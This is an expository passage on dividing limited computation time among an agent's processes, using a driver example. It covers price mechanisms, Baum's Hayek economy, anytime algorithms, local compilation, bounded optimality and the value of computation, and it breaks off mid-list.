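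The jobs happen to fit the budget exactly in this case. With 103 units, the same procedure leaves three unused and again yields 164, while the best plan (eight large jobs and eleven small ones) yields 168. But the agent can never lose more than the value of one job this way, and that value becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows.

The Shapley–Folkman theorem, which concerns sums of sets, generalizes this result. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) explains that, roughly, averaging many irregular sets gives a less irregular set. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) reviews a resulting bound on the duality gap that depends on the number of limits and on how far the value curves depart from diminishing returns, but not on the number of processes. If an agent has one budget and thousands of small computations to choose from, the gap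 will be a tiny part of its total value. The driver has only two or three large tasks, so the theorem gives much less reassurance in that case.

### Finding the price

The right price can be found without solving the whole problem first, because whoever sets it needs to know only how total demand responds to the price, not each process's curve. *ZEBRA* uses a simple search, which works because total demand never rises when the price does. In the driver's case, suppose the right price is known to lie between 1 and 4. At the midpoint, 2.5, the processes demand 7.2 units, so the price is too high. At 1.75, the midpoint of the lower half, they demand 14.7, so the price is too low. At 2.125, midway between those two prices, they demand 9.97, which is close enough.

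But if each of those three rounds took one unit of time, the remaining seven units would be worth at most 35.5, less than an even split of all ten. The driver would do better to remember a price from similar junctions. This takes almost no time, but the remembered price can be wrong when the situation changes, as it is when the pedestrian appears.

A price also requires the value of both tasks to be measured in the same unit. If A's success were measured in cyclists noticed and B's in turns recalled, nobody could say whether a tenth of a second was worth 2.12 to both. The figures of 12 and 6 in the driver's curves already include a judgement about how much each task matters to the driver as a whole. A price removes the need to compare every possible division of time, but somebody must still make that judgement.

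Economists have long described a way for markets to find prices by trial and error. An auctioneer announces a price, the participants report their demands, and the auctioneer raises the price if they ask for too much and lowers it if they ask for too little. Whether the price settles depends on the size of the adjustment. If the driver's price starts at 1 and changes by 0.05 for each unit of excess demand, it jumps to 2.75 and then settles towards the right value, 2.12. If it changes by 0.25 per unit, it ends up alternating between about 1.74, where the processes demand 14.8 units, and 2.95, where they demand 5.2, even when it starts close to 2.12.

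*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) describes a system that finds prices in a related way. Its participants submit whole demand curves, and a separate auction for each good searches for the price at which supply meets demand. Wellman tested it on a small transport network in which two shippers each have to move ten units of cargo, in opposite directions. Each can divide the cargo between a shorter route and a longer one. Both longer routes use the same link, and the cost per unit on every link rises with traffic.

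In the first version, the shippers on a link shared its total cost in proportion to their use, so each paid the average cost per unit. Each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, and the total cost was 1143, compared with a lowest possible cost of 1136. The shippers chose sensibly at the prices they faced, but an extra unit on the shared link also makes the other shipper's cargo more expensive to move, and the average cost leaves out most of that added expense. Wellman then added a carrier for each link, which set the price per unit at the cost of carrying one more unit. The price of the shared link rose from 16.3 to 22.1, and the total cost fell to 1136. By his cost formulas, each shipper then sends about 2.14 units over that link.

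The test shows that separate choices can add up to the best overall plan if the price includes the effect on everyone else. But the improvement was only about 0.6%, and the market with carriers took 36 rounds of bidding to get within 10% of the right cargo movements and 72 to get within 1%. Wellman's market allocated cargo transport, so those rounds did not use up the resource it was dividing. For an agent whose own computation is the scarce resource, such a small gain might well not be worth the computation used for bidding.

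Wellman also notes that increasing returns can leave a market without an efficient solution, or without any solution. His guarantee that prices will settle holds only if a rise in the price of one good does not reduce demand for the others. That condition fails when goods are useful only together, as perception and planning often are. Prices also oscillated when all the participants updated their bids at once, because each overreacted to the same information.

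Market power is less of a problem inside an agent than in a human economy. A firm that bought 80% of a scarce material might buy less to keep the price down. Process A takes 80% of the driver's time, but the designer can program it to ignore its own effect on the price.

### An economy of small programs

The most ambitious proposals would use prices to allocate all of a computer's resources. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes a system in which the owners of processor time and storage charge programs for using them. Programs pass their costs on to the programs they serve, and eventually to the user. If input prices reflect what the resources are worth elsewhere, a program needs to check only whether its product sells for more than its inputs cost. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposes scheduling the processor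 by auction.

Miller and Drexler recognise that trade itself uses computation. For very small programs, even the accounting would use more computation than better decisions could save. Accounting is worthwhile for somewhat larger programs, but negotiation is worthwhile only for large ones. Miller and Drexler expect small programs to group together into "firms" with simple internal rules, much as people form companies to avoid negotiating every task.

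Baum later built a working economy of programs and called it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he claimed that its prices learn to estimate the future reward from using each program. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a later version. It consists of many small programs, or modules, each with some money, which work on a puzzle as follows:

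1. Each module simulates what it would do from the current position and estimates the value of the position it would reach. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves.
3. It then collects any reward for solving the puzzle, along with the winning bid in the next auction.
4. Each module pays a small tax for every instruction it executes.
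5. Modules that have become rich create altered copies of themselves, give them starting money, and take a share of their profits. The system removes modules whose money falls below their starting capital.

Suppose a module buys the current position for 3, makes some moves, and sells the new position for 5. If it executed 100,000 instructions, taxed at a millionth of a unit each, it pays 0.1 in tax and keeps 1.9. It profits only if the next bidder values the improvement at more than the tax, and that bidder's valuation depends on what later modules can do with the position. A reward at the end of a long solution can therefore reach modules that acted near the beginning.

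Baum and Durdanovic base the design on principles from economics. Every part of the world has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and payments between modules neither create nor destroy money. If the modules also accept only profitable trades, a new module can make money only by increasing the total reward the system earns. This is a form of decomposition, because each module's profit reliably indicates its contribution to the whole.

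Their main test was a block-stacking puzzle. The system had to copy a template stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks one at a time among three other stacks, and it was rewarded only for a finished copy. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block templates, using hundreds of modules in sequence. They also tried other learning methods, and the best of these reached eight blocks on an easier version of the task.

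Hayek's 200-block result and the rival method's eight-block result both depended on a hand-written function that counts the correct blocks so far. Without it, Hayek solved problems with templates of about 50 blocks. On Rubik's cube, Hayek unscrambled about half the cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by random variation. It solved 15 of 40 commercial sliding-car puzzles across all runs, and nine in the best single run.

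Baum and Durdanovic's most informative experiments are those that departed from their own rules. More than once, programming errors let modules gain money without solving puzzles, and the modules learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating. When the system chose auction winners at random, with better odds for higher bids, it never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. With this change, a module that already owned the position could no longer keep it by outbidding the others, as it could under the original rules.

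Too high a tax on computation also destroyed the economy. Money drained out faster than the modules could earn it, until only essentially random modules were left. The tax therefore had to be very small. Baum and Durdanovic chose its rate by hand, along with several other constants, and did little tuning, so the price of computation came from them and not from Hayek's auctions, which set prices for positions in a puzzle. The bidding also used a lot of computation. A typical population had a thousand or more modules, and in each auction any module with enough money to beat the best bid so far would run its program to work out an offer, although only one of them would get to act.

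## Combining procedures that depend on one another

Hayek's modules worked in sequence, so the value of one module's work depended on what later modules could do with it. Perception and planning are connected in the same way. The driver has to see where the lanes run before planning a path through the junction, but seeing them clearly is useless if it leaves no time to plan.

Suppose the driver has ten units of time for both. With invented numbers, let x units of looking give a picture of the junction with quality x/(x + 1), where 1 would be perfect. Let y units of planning turn the picture into a plan that captures a fraction y/(y + 4) of the picture's quality. The quality of the plan is then the product,

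Q = x/(x + 1) × y/(y + 4).

| Units looking | Units planning | Quality of picture | Fraction captured | Quality of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.78 | 0.62 | **0.48** |
| 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Looking reaches half its maximum after one unit of time and planning only after four, so planning should get more of the time. Marginal returns are equal at the best split, as they were for the cyclist and the turn, but here the marginal return on each stage depends on how much time the other gets. A fourth unit of looking adds 0.03 to the plan's quality if the driver has six units for planning, and 0.01 if they have one.

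The stages can still be optimised separately. As with the simpler product of two shares, a penalty on the logarithmic scale (here about 0.06 per unit) gives each stage its correct share. But this no longer works if the driver also spends time watching the cyclist and the value of watching adds to the value of the plan. It would then help to have a single value curve for looking and planning together, which the designer could compare with the curve for watching.

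### Performance profiles

An *anytime algorithm* is a procedure that gives a better answer the longer it runs. Russell and Subramanian trace the term to 1988 work by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, and give the example of game-playing programs that search one move ahead, then two, then three. When time runs out, such a program can play the best move from the deepest search it has finished.

The *performance profile* of an algorithm is the quality of its answer as a function of its run time. When the mail sorter runs its quick recogniser and then its slow one, the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.6 from then until 8 seconds, and 0.9 afterwards. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a ten-second period, the expected value of the program is the area under this profile divided by ten, which is (6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.54, the same figure as before.

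The quality of a planner's output also depends on the quality of its input. A *conditional performance profile* gives the output quality for every combination of input quality and run time. For example, with six units of run time, the driver's planner produces a plan of quality 0.30 from a picture of quality 0.5, and a plan of quality 0.48 from a picture of quality 0.8.

Zilberstein and Russell (1993), in *Anytime Sensing Planning and Action*, used these profiles in a robot navigation system. A library holds the conditional profile of each module. A compiler uses the profiles in advance to decide how to divide the time, and another component monitors the robot as it runs. Zilberstein and Russell treat sensing and carrying out plans as activities that also improve gradually with time, and they claim that the system guarantees the best division of time among the modules. That guarantee depends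 on the accuracy of the profiles, which someone has to measure.

Suppose that each recogniser a learning algorithm produces for the mail sorter is within ε of the best possible one with the same run time, and each estimate of accuracy is within δ of the truth. Russell and Subramanian show that the program that looks best on these estimates then falls short of the truly best program by at most ε + 2δ. The δ counts twice because the estimates may be too low for the better program and too high for the worse one. The errors don't build up along the sequence, because its value is a weighted average of the recognisers' accuracies.

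In a pipeline, errors at different stages can multiply, so this limit doesn't carry over. Still, a misestimate happens to do little harm in the driver's pipeline. A driver who thought that planning improved half as fast as it does, using y/(y + 8) instead of y/(y + 4), would spend 3.1 units looking and 6.9 planning, and would lose less than 1% of the quality.

### When the agent does not know its deadline

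The split of 3.6 and 6.4 is best only for a driver who knows that there are ten units. If the cyclist reaches the junction early and the driver has to act after five, the driver will have planned for only 1.4 units, and the plan will have a quality of 0.20. A driver who had expected five units could have reached a quality of 0.29. A driver who has to act within the first 3.6 units will have no plan.

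A *contract algorithm* must be given its run time in advance. An *interruptible algorithm* can stop at any moment and give the best answer it has so far. Looking and planning might each be interruptible, but the pipeline that combines them is a contract algorithm, because it produces nothing until the second stage begins. A designer who builds an agent from interruptible parts may therefore lose the ability to stop it at any moment and get a useful answer.

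In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein found a simple way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs the algorithm with a time limit of one unit, then starts again with two, then four, then eight, and so on. Whenever it has to stop, it uses the answer from the last run it finished.

The runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 units. The worst moment to stop is just before a run finishes. Just before 15 units, for example, the agent has only the answer from the four-unit run, although it could have used almost all of the 15 units for a single run if it had known the deadline. The ratio of 15 to 4 is 3.75, and for later runs it approaches 4 without reaching it. The agent therefore always has an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm could have produced in a quarter of the elapsed time.

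Doubling is the best fixed rate of growth. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is lowest, at 4, when r is 2. Tripling the length each time gives 4.5, as does making each run 50% longer than the last. The agent can do better than these ratios if a long run can start from the results of a shorter one, because it repeats less work.

A plan made in a quarter of the time can have much less than half the quality. If the driver uses this method and has to act after ten units, they have the plan from the four-unit run, which has a quality of 0.22 if they divide time in whole units. If they had known the deadline, the quality would have been 0.48. A driver who could think four times as fast would get through 40 units' worth of thought in the same period, enough to finish a 16-unit run with a quality of 0.61.

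### Compiling a program one module at a time

The remaining problem is to divide a known amount of time among modules that feed one another. The general method is *local compilation*, which *Optimal Composition of Real-Time Systems* (1996), also by Zilberstein and Russell, sets out. It works from the inputs towards the final output:

1. Start with the modules that need no input from other modules, and tabulate the quality each can reach for every amount of time.
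2. Take a module whose inputs all have tables. For each total amount of time, try every way of dividing it between the module and its inputs, and use the module's conditional profile to find the quality that results. Record the best quality and the division that produced it.
3. Treat this module and everything that feeds it as a single module with the new table, and repeat until only one table is left.
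4. Look up the agent's actual budget in the last table, and work back through the earlier ones to find each module's share.

For looking and planning, in whole units, the new table includes these entries:

| Total units | Looking | Planning | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.48 |

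Now suppose that each unit spent watching the cyclist adds 0.05 to the total. With the table, the designer has to compare only eleven options, one for each amount of time the pipeline might get, instead of all 66 ways of dividing ten units among the three processes. The best option gives five units to the pipeline (two for looking and three for planning) and five to watching, for a total of 0.54.

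There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 units among ten modules. If the modules form a chain, local compilation checks about 46,000 divisions and also finds the best plan for every smaller budget. Russell and Subramanian report that the work grows only in proportion to the number of modules, provided that the program is a tree, where each module's output goes to just one other module, and that there is a fixed limit on how many inputs a module can have.

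The table also shows that a pipeline can have increasing returns even when every stage has diminishing returns. The first unit is worth nothing, because a picture without a plan has no value. The second is worth 0.10, and after that the returns mostly shrink. Prices can therefore fail for a pipeline with little time in the same way they fail for indivisible jobs.

### Why the local method works

Suppose the best division of time for a whole program gives one branch of the tree seven units. If the branch doesn't make the best use of them, the designer can switch it to the plan that does. This raises the quality of what the branch passes on and changes nothing else, so the final output stays the same or improves. There is therefore always a best plan in which every branch makes the best use of its own total, and the designer needs to keep only the best entry for each total.

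This argument assumes that a better input never leads to a worse output, a condition known as *input monotonicity*. The condition can fail if a planner takes a long time to read a detailed map. Suppose that a detailed map and a rough one each take three units to make. With two units of planning, the detailed map leads to a plan of quality 0.3 and the rough one to 0.5. With six units, they lead to 0.8 and 0.6. The compiler's table for map-making will keep only the detailed map, the better of the two, so an agent with five units in total will get 0.3 instead of 0.5. The condition would hold again if the planner could ignore the extra detail without spending time on it. *Observation subset selection as local compilation of performance profiles* (Radovilsky and Shimony, 2008) relaxes input monotonicity to choose which measurements to take. Its method finds approximately the best set when the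 quantities to measure depend on one another in a tree-shaped pattern.

The argument also works only if a single number captures everything about a branch's output that matters later. This was not true of the driver's second look, because a table that recorded only the number of cyclists caught would have ruled out the mirror.

### When two modules need the same result

The tree condition fails when one result has two uses. Suppose the driver looks at the lanes once and then makes two plans from the same picture, one for the turn and one for stopping if a pedestrian steps out. Each plan works as before, and the total value is the sum of their qualities. With x units of looking, and y and z units on the two plans, the value is

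x/(x + 1) × [y/(y + 4) + z/(z + 4)].

Of the three modules, looking feeds the other two. Local compilation makes a table for the turn that includes looking time, and an identical table for the stop with its own looking time. It then divides the ten units between the two tables. The best division it can find has a total value of 0.57 and gives each table five units, two for looking and three for planning, so the plan includes the same look twice.

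Deleting the extra look frees two units, but tables for single plans can't show where to use them. Adding one to each plan raises the total to 0.67. Adding one to the look and one to either plan raises it to 0.70, the best possible total in whole units. Two units of looking were right for each plan on its own, given five units, but the driver should now look for three because both plans gain from a better picture.

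When only one result is reused, the designer can still get around the problem by fixing the time for it in advance. Once the looking time is fixed, say at three units, the rest forms a tree. The designer can solve that tree for each of the eleven possible looking times and keep the best answer. But each further reused result multiplies the number of cases. With five reused results and 100 units to divide, there are nearly 97 million combinations of times to try.

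No method is likely to avoid this growth altogether. The 1996 paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

The difficulty arises when tasks share work, as a simple case shows. Suppose that an agent can gather facts, each of which takes one unit of time. Each of its tasks needs two facts, takes no further time, and is worth 1. We can represent each fact as a point and each task as a line between the two facts it needs. An agent with k units can gather k facts, so it can complete at most k(k − 1)/2 tasks, one for every pair. It can complete that many if and only if there are k points with a line between every two of them. Deciding whether such points exist is the clique problem, a standard NP-complete problem. If no two tasks shared a fact, each task would take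 two units and it wouldn't matter which ones the agent chose.

Designers of real-time systems often restrict a problem so that they can solve it. *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) reviews systems partly by how each limits the complexity of its problems and algorithms, and by the drawbacks of those limits. A designer who assumes that tasks are independent can divide time among them quickly, but fewer systems fit that assumption. The tree condition is less restrictive because it allows modules to depend on one another as long as nothing is used twice.

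### Matching the best program on a faster machine

Even with a good way of dividing time, the parts may fall short of the best possible programs. Russell and Subramanian suspected that strict bounded optimality was too demanding a standard for general results, so they borrowed an idea from the theory of algorithms. Computer scientists care whether the time to sort n items grows like n log n or like n², but they ignore smaller differences, such as one step running twice as fast. This lets them analyse a program made of subroutines without knowing the exact speed of each.

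Their looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, allows the same tolerance by giving a program a faster machine than its rivals. Let V*(l, M, n) be the value of program l on machine M in the worst environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that runs k times as fast. The program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n above n₀.

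Another version of the definition uses the average environment instead of the worst, and in others, kM has k times as much memory.

The important restriction is that k must stay the same however complex the environment becomes. A sorting program that takes n² steps fails this test against one that takes n log₂ n, because to keep up it would need a machine about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. Russell and Subramanian prove that when only reaching a correct answer matters, and sooner is better, a program has this property exactly when it is optimal in the ordinary sense of complexity theory.

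In complexity theory, giving a program k times as long is equivalent to running it on a machine k times faster. The two can differ for an agent, because its program determines when deliberation stops, and deliberating longer can itself make the outcome worse. A person who keeps a taxi waiting while they choose a destination gains nothing from being allowed to think four times as long, since they pay for every minute. If they could think faster, they could do the same thinking for a lower fare.

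### Universal programs

The mail sorter needed a different program for each kind of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian show how to build a single *universal program* that is asymptotically bounded optimal under a fixed deadline, a random deadline or a constant penalty per second, as long as the kind of time pressure doesn't change how the actions rank.

The designer again uses the doubling method, running a program suited to a deadline of one unit, then one suited to two units, then four, and so on. Each program may need a faster machine to match the best program for its deadline. If none needs a speed-up of more than k, the whole sequence needs a speed-up of at most 4k.

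Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with the three processes that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best choice is to run nothing for a 1-second deadline, the 2-second process for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second process for an 8-second deadline. The universal program runs these choices in order, so it runs the 2-second process twice. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one produced on the ordinary machine by the best sequence for a random deadline in the first 10 seconds.

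On the ordinary machine, the universal program does much worse. It finishes the 2-second process after 2 seconds, runs it again for no benefit, and would finish the 7-second process only after 11 seconds, past the deadline. Its expected value is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence. Leaving out the repeat would raise it to 0.21.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can stop at the signal. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result, the right time to stop depends on the rate of that loss, which the universal program doesn't contain. Russell and Subramanian therefore supply an "aspiration level", the quality that a program designed for that rate would have reached when it acted. The universal program stops as soon as it has an answer that good. On a fast enough machine, this happens no later than the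 specialised program would have acted. But setting the level requires knowing how well the specialised program would do, so the universal program still leaves some design work for each rate.

They also tested the construction on the simulated mail sorter. At every arrival rate they tried, the universal program on a machine four times as fast sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the best program on the ordinary machine. This agrees with the theorem but reveals little about how the universal program would compare with a specialised one on equal hardware.

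### Building blocks and what they cost

Universal programs are useful as components because their designers don't need to know what deadlines the finished system will face. Suppose one team builds a perception module and another builds a planner. If there is a way to divide any known amount of time between the two, as local compilation does for trees, the doubling method makes the combination universal too. Russell and Subramanian hope this will split the design of complex agents into two problems, choosing which components to connect and deciding how to divide time among them.

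The result is optimal only among the possible combinations of those components. A single program that handled both looking and planning might do better than any combination of the two modules, and the construction would not reveal this. The construction also doesn't help with choosing the components, which is the harder problem for most agents. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will remain good over a fair range of machines, as long as the machine is neither so small that a slight change in speed calls for a different design nor so powerful that it can compute the ideal action outright.

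The constants can also multiply. Suppose a designer makes each module interruptible by doubling, builds a larger module from them, and then uses doubling again to make that one interruptible. Each layer can require a machine four times as fast, so two layers may require one 16 times as fast, and three layers 64 times. This doesn't matter to a theorist who only wants to know whether some constant exists, but an agent with a fixed brain or processor can't switch to a faster machine, so it has to accept worse answers.

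In the driver's pipeline, a plan made with ten units and a known deadline has a quality of 0.48. One layer of doubling guarantees only the quality achievable in a quarter of that time, which is 0.14. Two layers guarantee only the quality achievable in a sixteenth, which is less than 0.02. The driver would usually do better than these worst cases, but a designer can avoid the second loss entirely. The modules inside the pipeline don't need to be interruptible, because the compiler specifies each one's running time in advance. The designer can therefore leave them as contract algorithms and apply the doubling method once, to the finished program.

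## Choosing the next computation

Local compilation fixes each module's running time before the agent starts. But the result of one computation can change which computation the agent should run next. If the driver's first glance shows an empty road, watching longer is probably a waste of time. If it shows a cyclist swerving, the driver can put off recalling the turn. To use such results, an agent can choose one computation at a time and decide after each whether to run another or act. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop.

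### What a computation is worth

The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the action the agent ends up choosing, minus the cost of the computation. Suppose an agent would take action α if it had to act now, and would take action α_S after running computation S. Then

value of S = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − cost of S,

where U is the utility of an action. A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. If the driver is going to turn left anyway, working out exactly how good the left turn is gains nothing.

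The formula doesn't specify what the agent does after S. It might act at once, or it might run more computations that build on the result. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of S as the improvement from running S and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The difference between stopping after S and continuing matters even in very small problems.

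### Two facts that are worthless alone

Suppose the driver can stay on the main road, which is worth 10 for certain, or take a back road with two stretches. The back road is worth X + Y, where X and Y are each 0 or 6 with equal chance. The driver can learn either number by recalling the last trip along that stretch, but each recall subtracts 0.1 from the value of the trip.

The back road has an expected value of 6, so without further thought the driver stays on the main road. Learning that X is 6 raises the back road's expected value to 9, which is still less than the main road's 10. Learning X alone is therefore worth nothing, and the same is true of Y. But if the driver learns both, there is a one in four chance that the back road is worth 12, which is 2 more than the main road, so learning both is worth 0.5.

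A driver who looks only one step ahead expects a recollection to lose 0.1 and gain nothing, and so stops deliberating at once. A better plan is to recall X, and go on to Y only if X is 6. This plan finds every case in which the back road is better. It takes 1.5 recollections on average, which reduces the gain by 0.15 and leaves 0.35. Recalling both stretches every time leaves 0.3.

Now suppose roadworks lower the main road's value to 8. If X is 6, the back road's expected value is 9, so the driver would take it instead. Learning X alone is therefore worth 0.5, even though the back road hasn't changed.

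| Value of main road | Benefit of learning X alone | Benefit of learning X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the main road is worth 10, all the benefit comes from the second fact. At 8, each fact contributes half, and at 6 the second adds nothing. Thinking about the back road can therefore have increasing, constant or diminishing returns, depending on the value of the main road. A designer can't draw a value curve for this process by studying the back road alone.

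### What Russell and Wefald assumed

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a practical method for choosing computations in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises it, the ideal agent keeps running whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts. The agent can't know those values without doing the computations, so Russell and Wefald made several simplifying assumptions:

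- *Separate time cost*: the cost of thinking depends only on how long it takes, and not on which action follows. The agent then doesn't need to work out how much delay would harm each action.
- *Greedy choice*: the agent compares single computations instead of sequences of them. With ten computations available, there are ten possible first steps but 5,040 possible sequences of four.
- *Single step*: the agent values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards. This removes the need to predict what it would go on to compute.
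- *Independent branches*: a computation about one option changes the agent's estimate of that option only, so the agent can leave its estimates of the others alone.

The first assumption fails if delay reduces the value of some actions more than others, as when one treatment works only if a doctor gives it early. Horvitz allows for this by making the total value of an inference a general function of its benefit and the harm from delay, which may depend on each other.

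Under all four assumptions the value of a computation is easy to write down. Suppose the best option so far is worth α, and a computation will change the estimate for another option to some number x, with probability density p(x). The expected benefit is

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, over all x above α.

When a computation is about an option other than the current best, only estimates above α count, because only those change the agent's choice. When it is about the current best option, the benefit comes from estimates that fall below the runner-up's value. In both cases, the formula includes the value of another option. Independence lets the agent predict the result of thinking about the back road without considering the main road, but the agent still needs the main road's value to know what that result is worth.

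In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013, first published in 1990), Russell applied this formula to the board game Othello. His program examined one position at a time and skipped any that could not affect its choice of move. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and both programs judged positions with the same function. Against a two-move search, each program won eight games, and Russell's examined about 9,000 positions to the other's 45,000. Against a six-move search, Russell's program won six games out of eight and examined about a sixtieth as many positions as its opponent. These are small samples, and the counts leave out the time Russell's program spent deciding which positions to examine.

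An earlier version of the program had also beaten alpha-beta search, although Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. The assumption causes little error while a single computation can still change the choice, but in the driver's case it fails from the start.

### Computations as moves in a decision problem

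*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2012) drops the single-step assumption and treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's latest choice. The state is the list of results computed so far. Each computation adds a result to the list and subtracts c from the agent's utility. When the agent stops, it receives μ, the expected utility of the option that looks best given those results. If it stops after N computations, its expected net value is E[μ − cN].

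Hay and colleagues prove that a rule that looks only one step ahead may stop computing too early but never too late. In the driver's case, the one-step rule recalls a stretch of the back road if the main road is worth between 3.2 and 8.8. The best policy does so over the wider range from 0.6 to 11.4.

They also show that thinking is worthwhile exactly when the sure option's value falls within a single interval, and that this interval includes the current value of the best other option. For the driver, the interval runs from 0.6 to 11.4, which includes the back road's expected value of 6. A sure option can therefore make thinking pointless by being either clearly better or clearly worse than the rest.

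An agent following the best policy can lose more utility by deliberating than the decision is worth, though not on average. The expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the utility lost per computation. But Hay and colleagues give a case in which the best policy can run for any length of time. One option succeeds half the time. Another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance, and the agent can simulate it as often as it likes. If two simulations give one success and one failure, the agent's beliefs return to what they were before the pair. If each simulation loses little enough utility that simulating was right at the start, it is still right now, because the agent can't recover the utility it has already lost. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of cancelling out (the paper gives 1/3), so long deliberations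 are rare but have no upper limit.

### Why a separate score for each option can fail

Programs that play games such as Go often choose which moves to simulate with methods designed for *bandit problems*. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next. Each play gives the gambler a payout and some information about that machine's payouts.

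Unlike a gambler's loss, a simulated loss does the player no harm, and simulating a bad move takes about as much computation as simulating a good one. As Hay and colleagues point out, bandit methods therefore simulate moves that look poor too rarely. They also have no rule for when to stop, because the gambler in a bandit problem plays forever.

Bandit problems can be solved by decomposition if the machines are independent and future payouts are discounted at a constant rate. In 1979 the statistician John Gittins proved that the gambler can then compute a score, or *index*, for each machine from that machine's record alone, and that always playing the machine with the highest index is optimal.

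No such rule works in general for choosing computations, even when the options are independent. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. A risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and a steady one is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance. The agent already knows the value of the third. It can pay 0.2 to learn the exact value of the risky option, and the same for the steady one. Solving the problem for three values of the known option gives these expected net gains over acting at once:

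| Value of known option | Examine the risky option first | Examine the steady option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.050** | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | **0.075** |
| 1 | 0.138 | **0.200** |

The agent should start with the risky option when the known option is worth less than 0.4, and with the steady option when the known option is worth slightly more. An index for each of these two options would depend only on that option, so changing the known option's value could not reverse their order.

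The reversal happens because learning that an option is poor helps only if the agent has a better one to switch to. Suppose the agent learns that the steady option is worth only 0.25. It can switch at once if the known option is worth 1, but if the known option is worth 0, it has nothing better to switch to unless it uses more computation to examine the risky option as well.

In a bandit problem, the gambler's total is the sum of payouts from separate machines, and a machine doesn't change while the gambler plays another. The gambler can therefore give each machine an index, which is the fixed payment per play that would be just as good as the chance to play that machine. A computation has no payout of its own and is useful only through its effect on the agent's final choice. Because the agent chooses the best of all the options, the value of that choice is not a sum of separate contributions.

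### Thinking about one option at a time

Hay and colleagues recover part of the decomposition with the *blinkered policy*. To score a computation about one option, the agent considers any number of further computations about that option alone and treats the best of the other options as having a known, fixed value. Each option then has its own small problem, and the total work grows only in proportion to the number of options.

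For the driver, the blinkered policy is best because both facts concern the back road. Under it, the driver recalls X, then recalls Y if X is 6, and nets 0.35. In the three-option example, the policy starts correctly when the known option is worth 0 or 1. When it is worth 0.5, the policy examines the risky option first and nets 0.05 instead of 0.075. Starting with the steady option is better in that case only because the agent can still examine the risky one if the first result is bad, a possibility the blinkered policy ignores.

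In a test with 25 options, the blinkered policy did clearly better than every other policy tested, including the one-step rule and a bandit method with a good stopping rule added. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for computation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues also tested a related rule in small-board Go. It chose which first moves to simulate by estimating the value of the information, and left deeper moves to the usual bandit method. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a program that used the bandit method throughout. It could also stop early and save unused simulations for later moves. The opportunity cost of a simulation was then the value of having one more later in the game. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately, so they used a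 fixed value and chose it by playing calibration games.

### Several decisions with different deadlines

An agent may also have several decisions ahead of it, each with its own deadline. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) calls the division of thinking time among such decisions *deliberation scheduling*. Its example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects come into view at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but it has only one processor for all the objects in view.

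If every decision has diminishing returns, the robot can find the best schedule by working backwards:

1. Start at the last deadline and divide the time before it into small slices.
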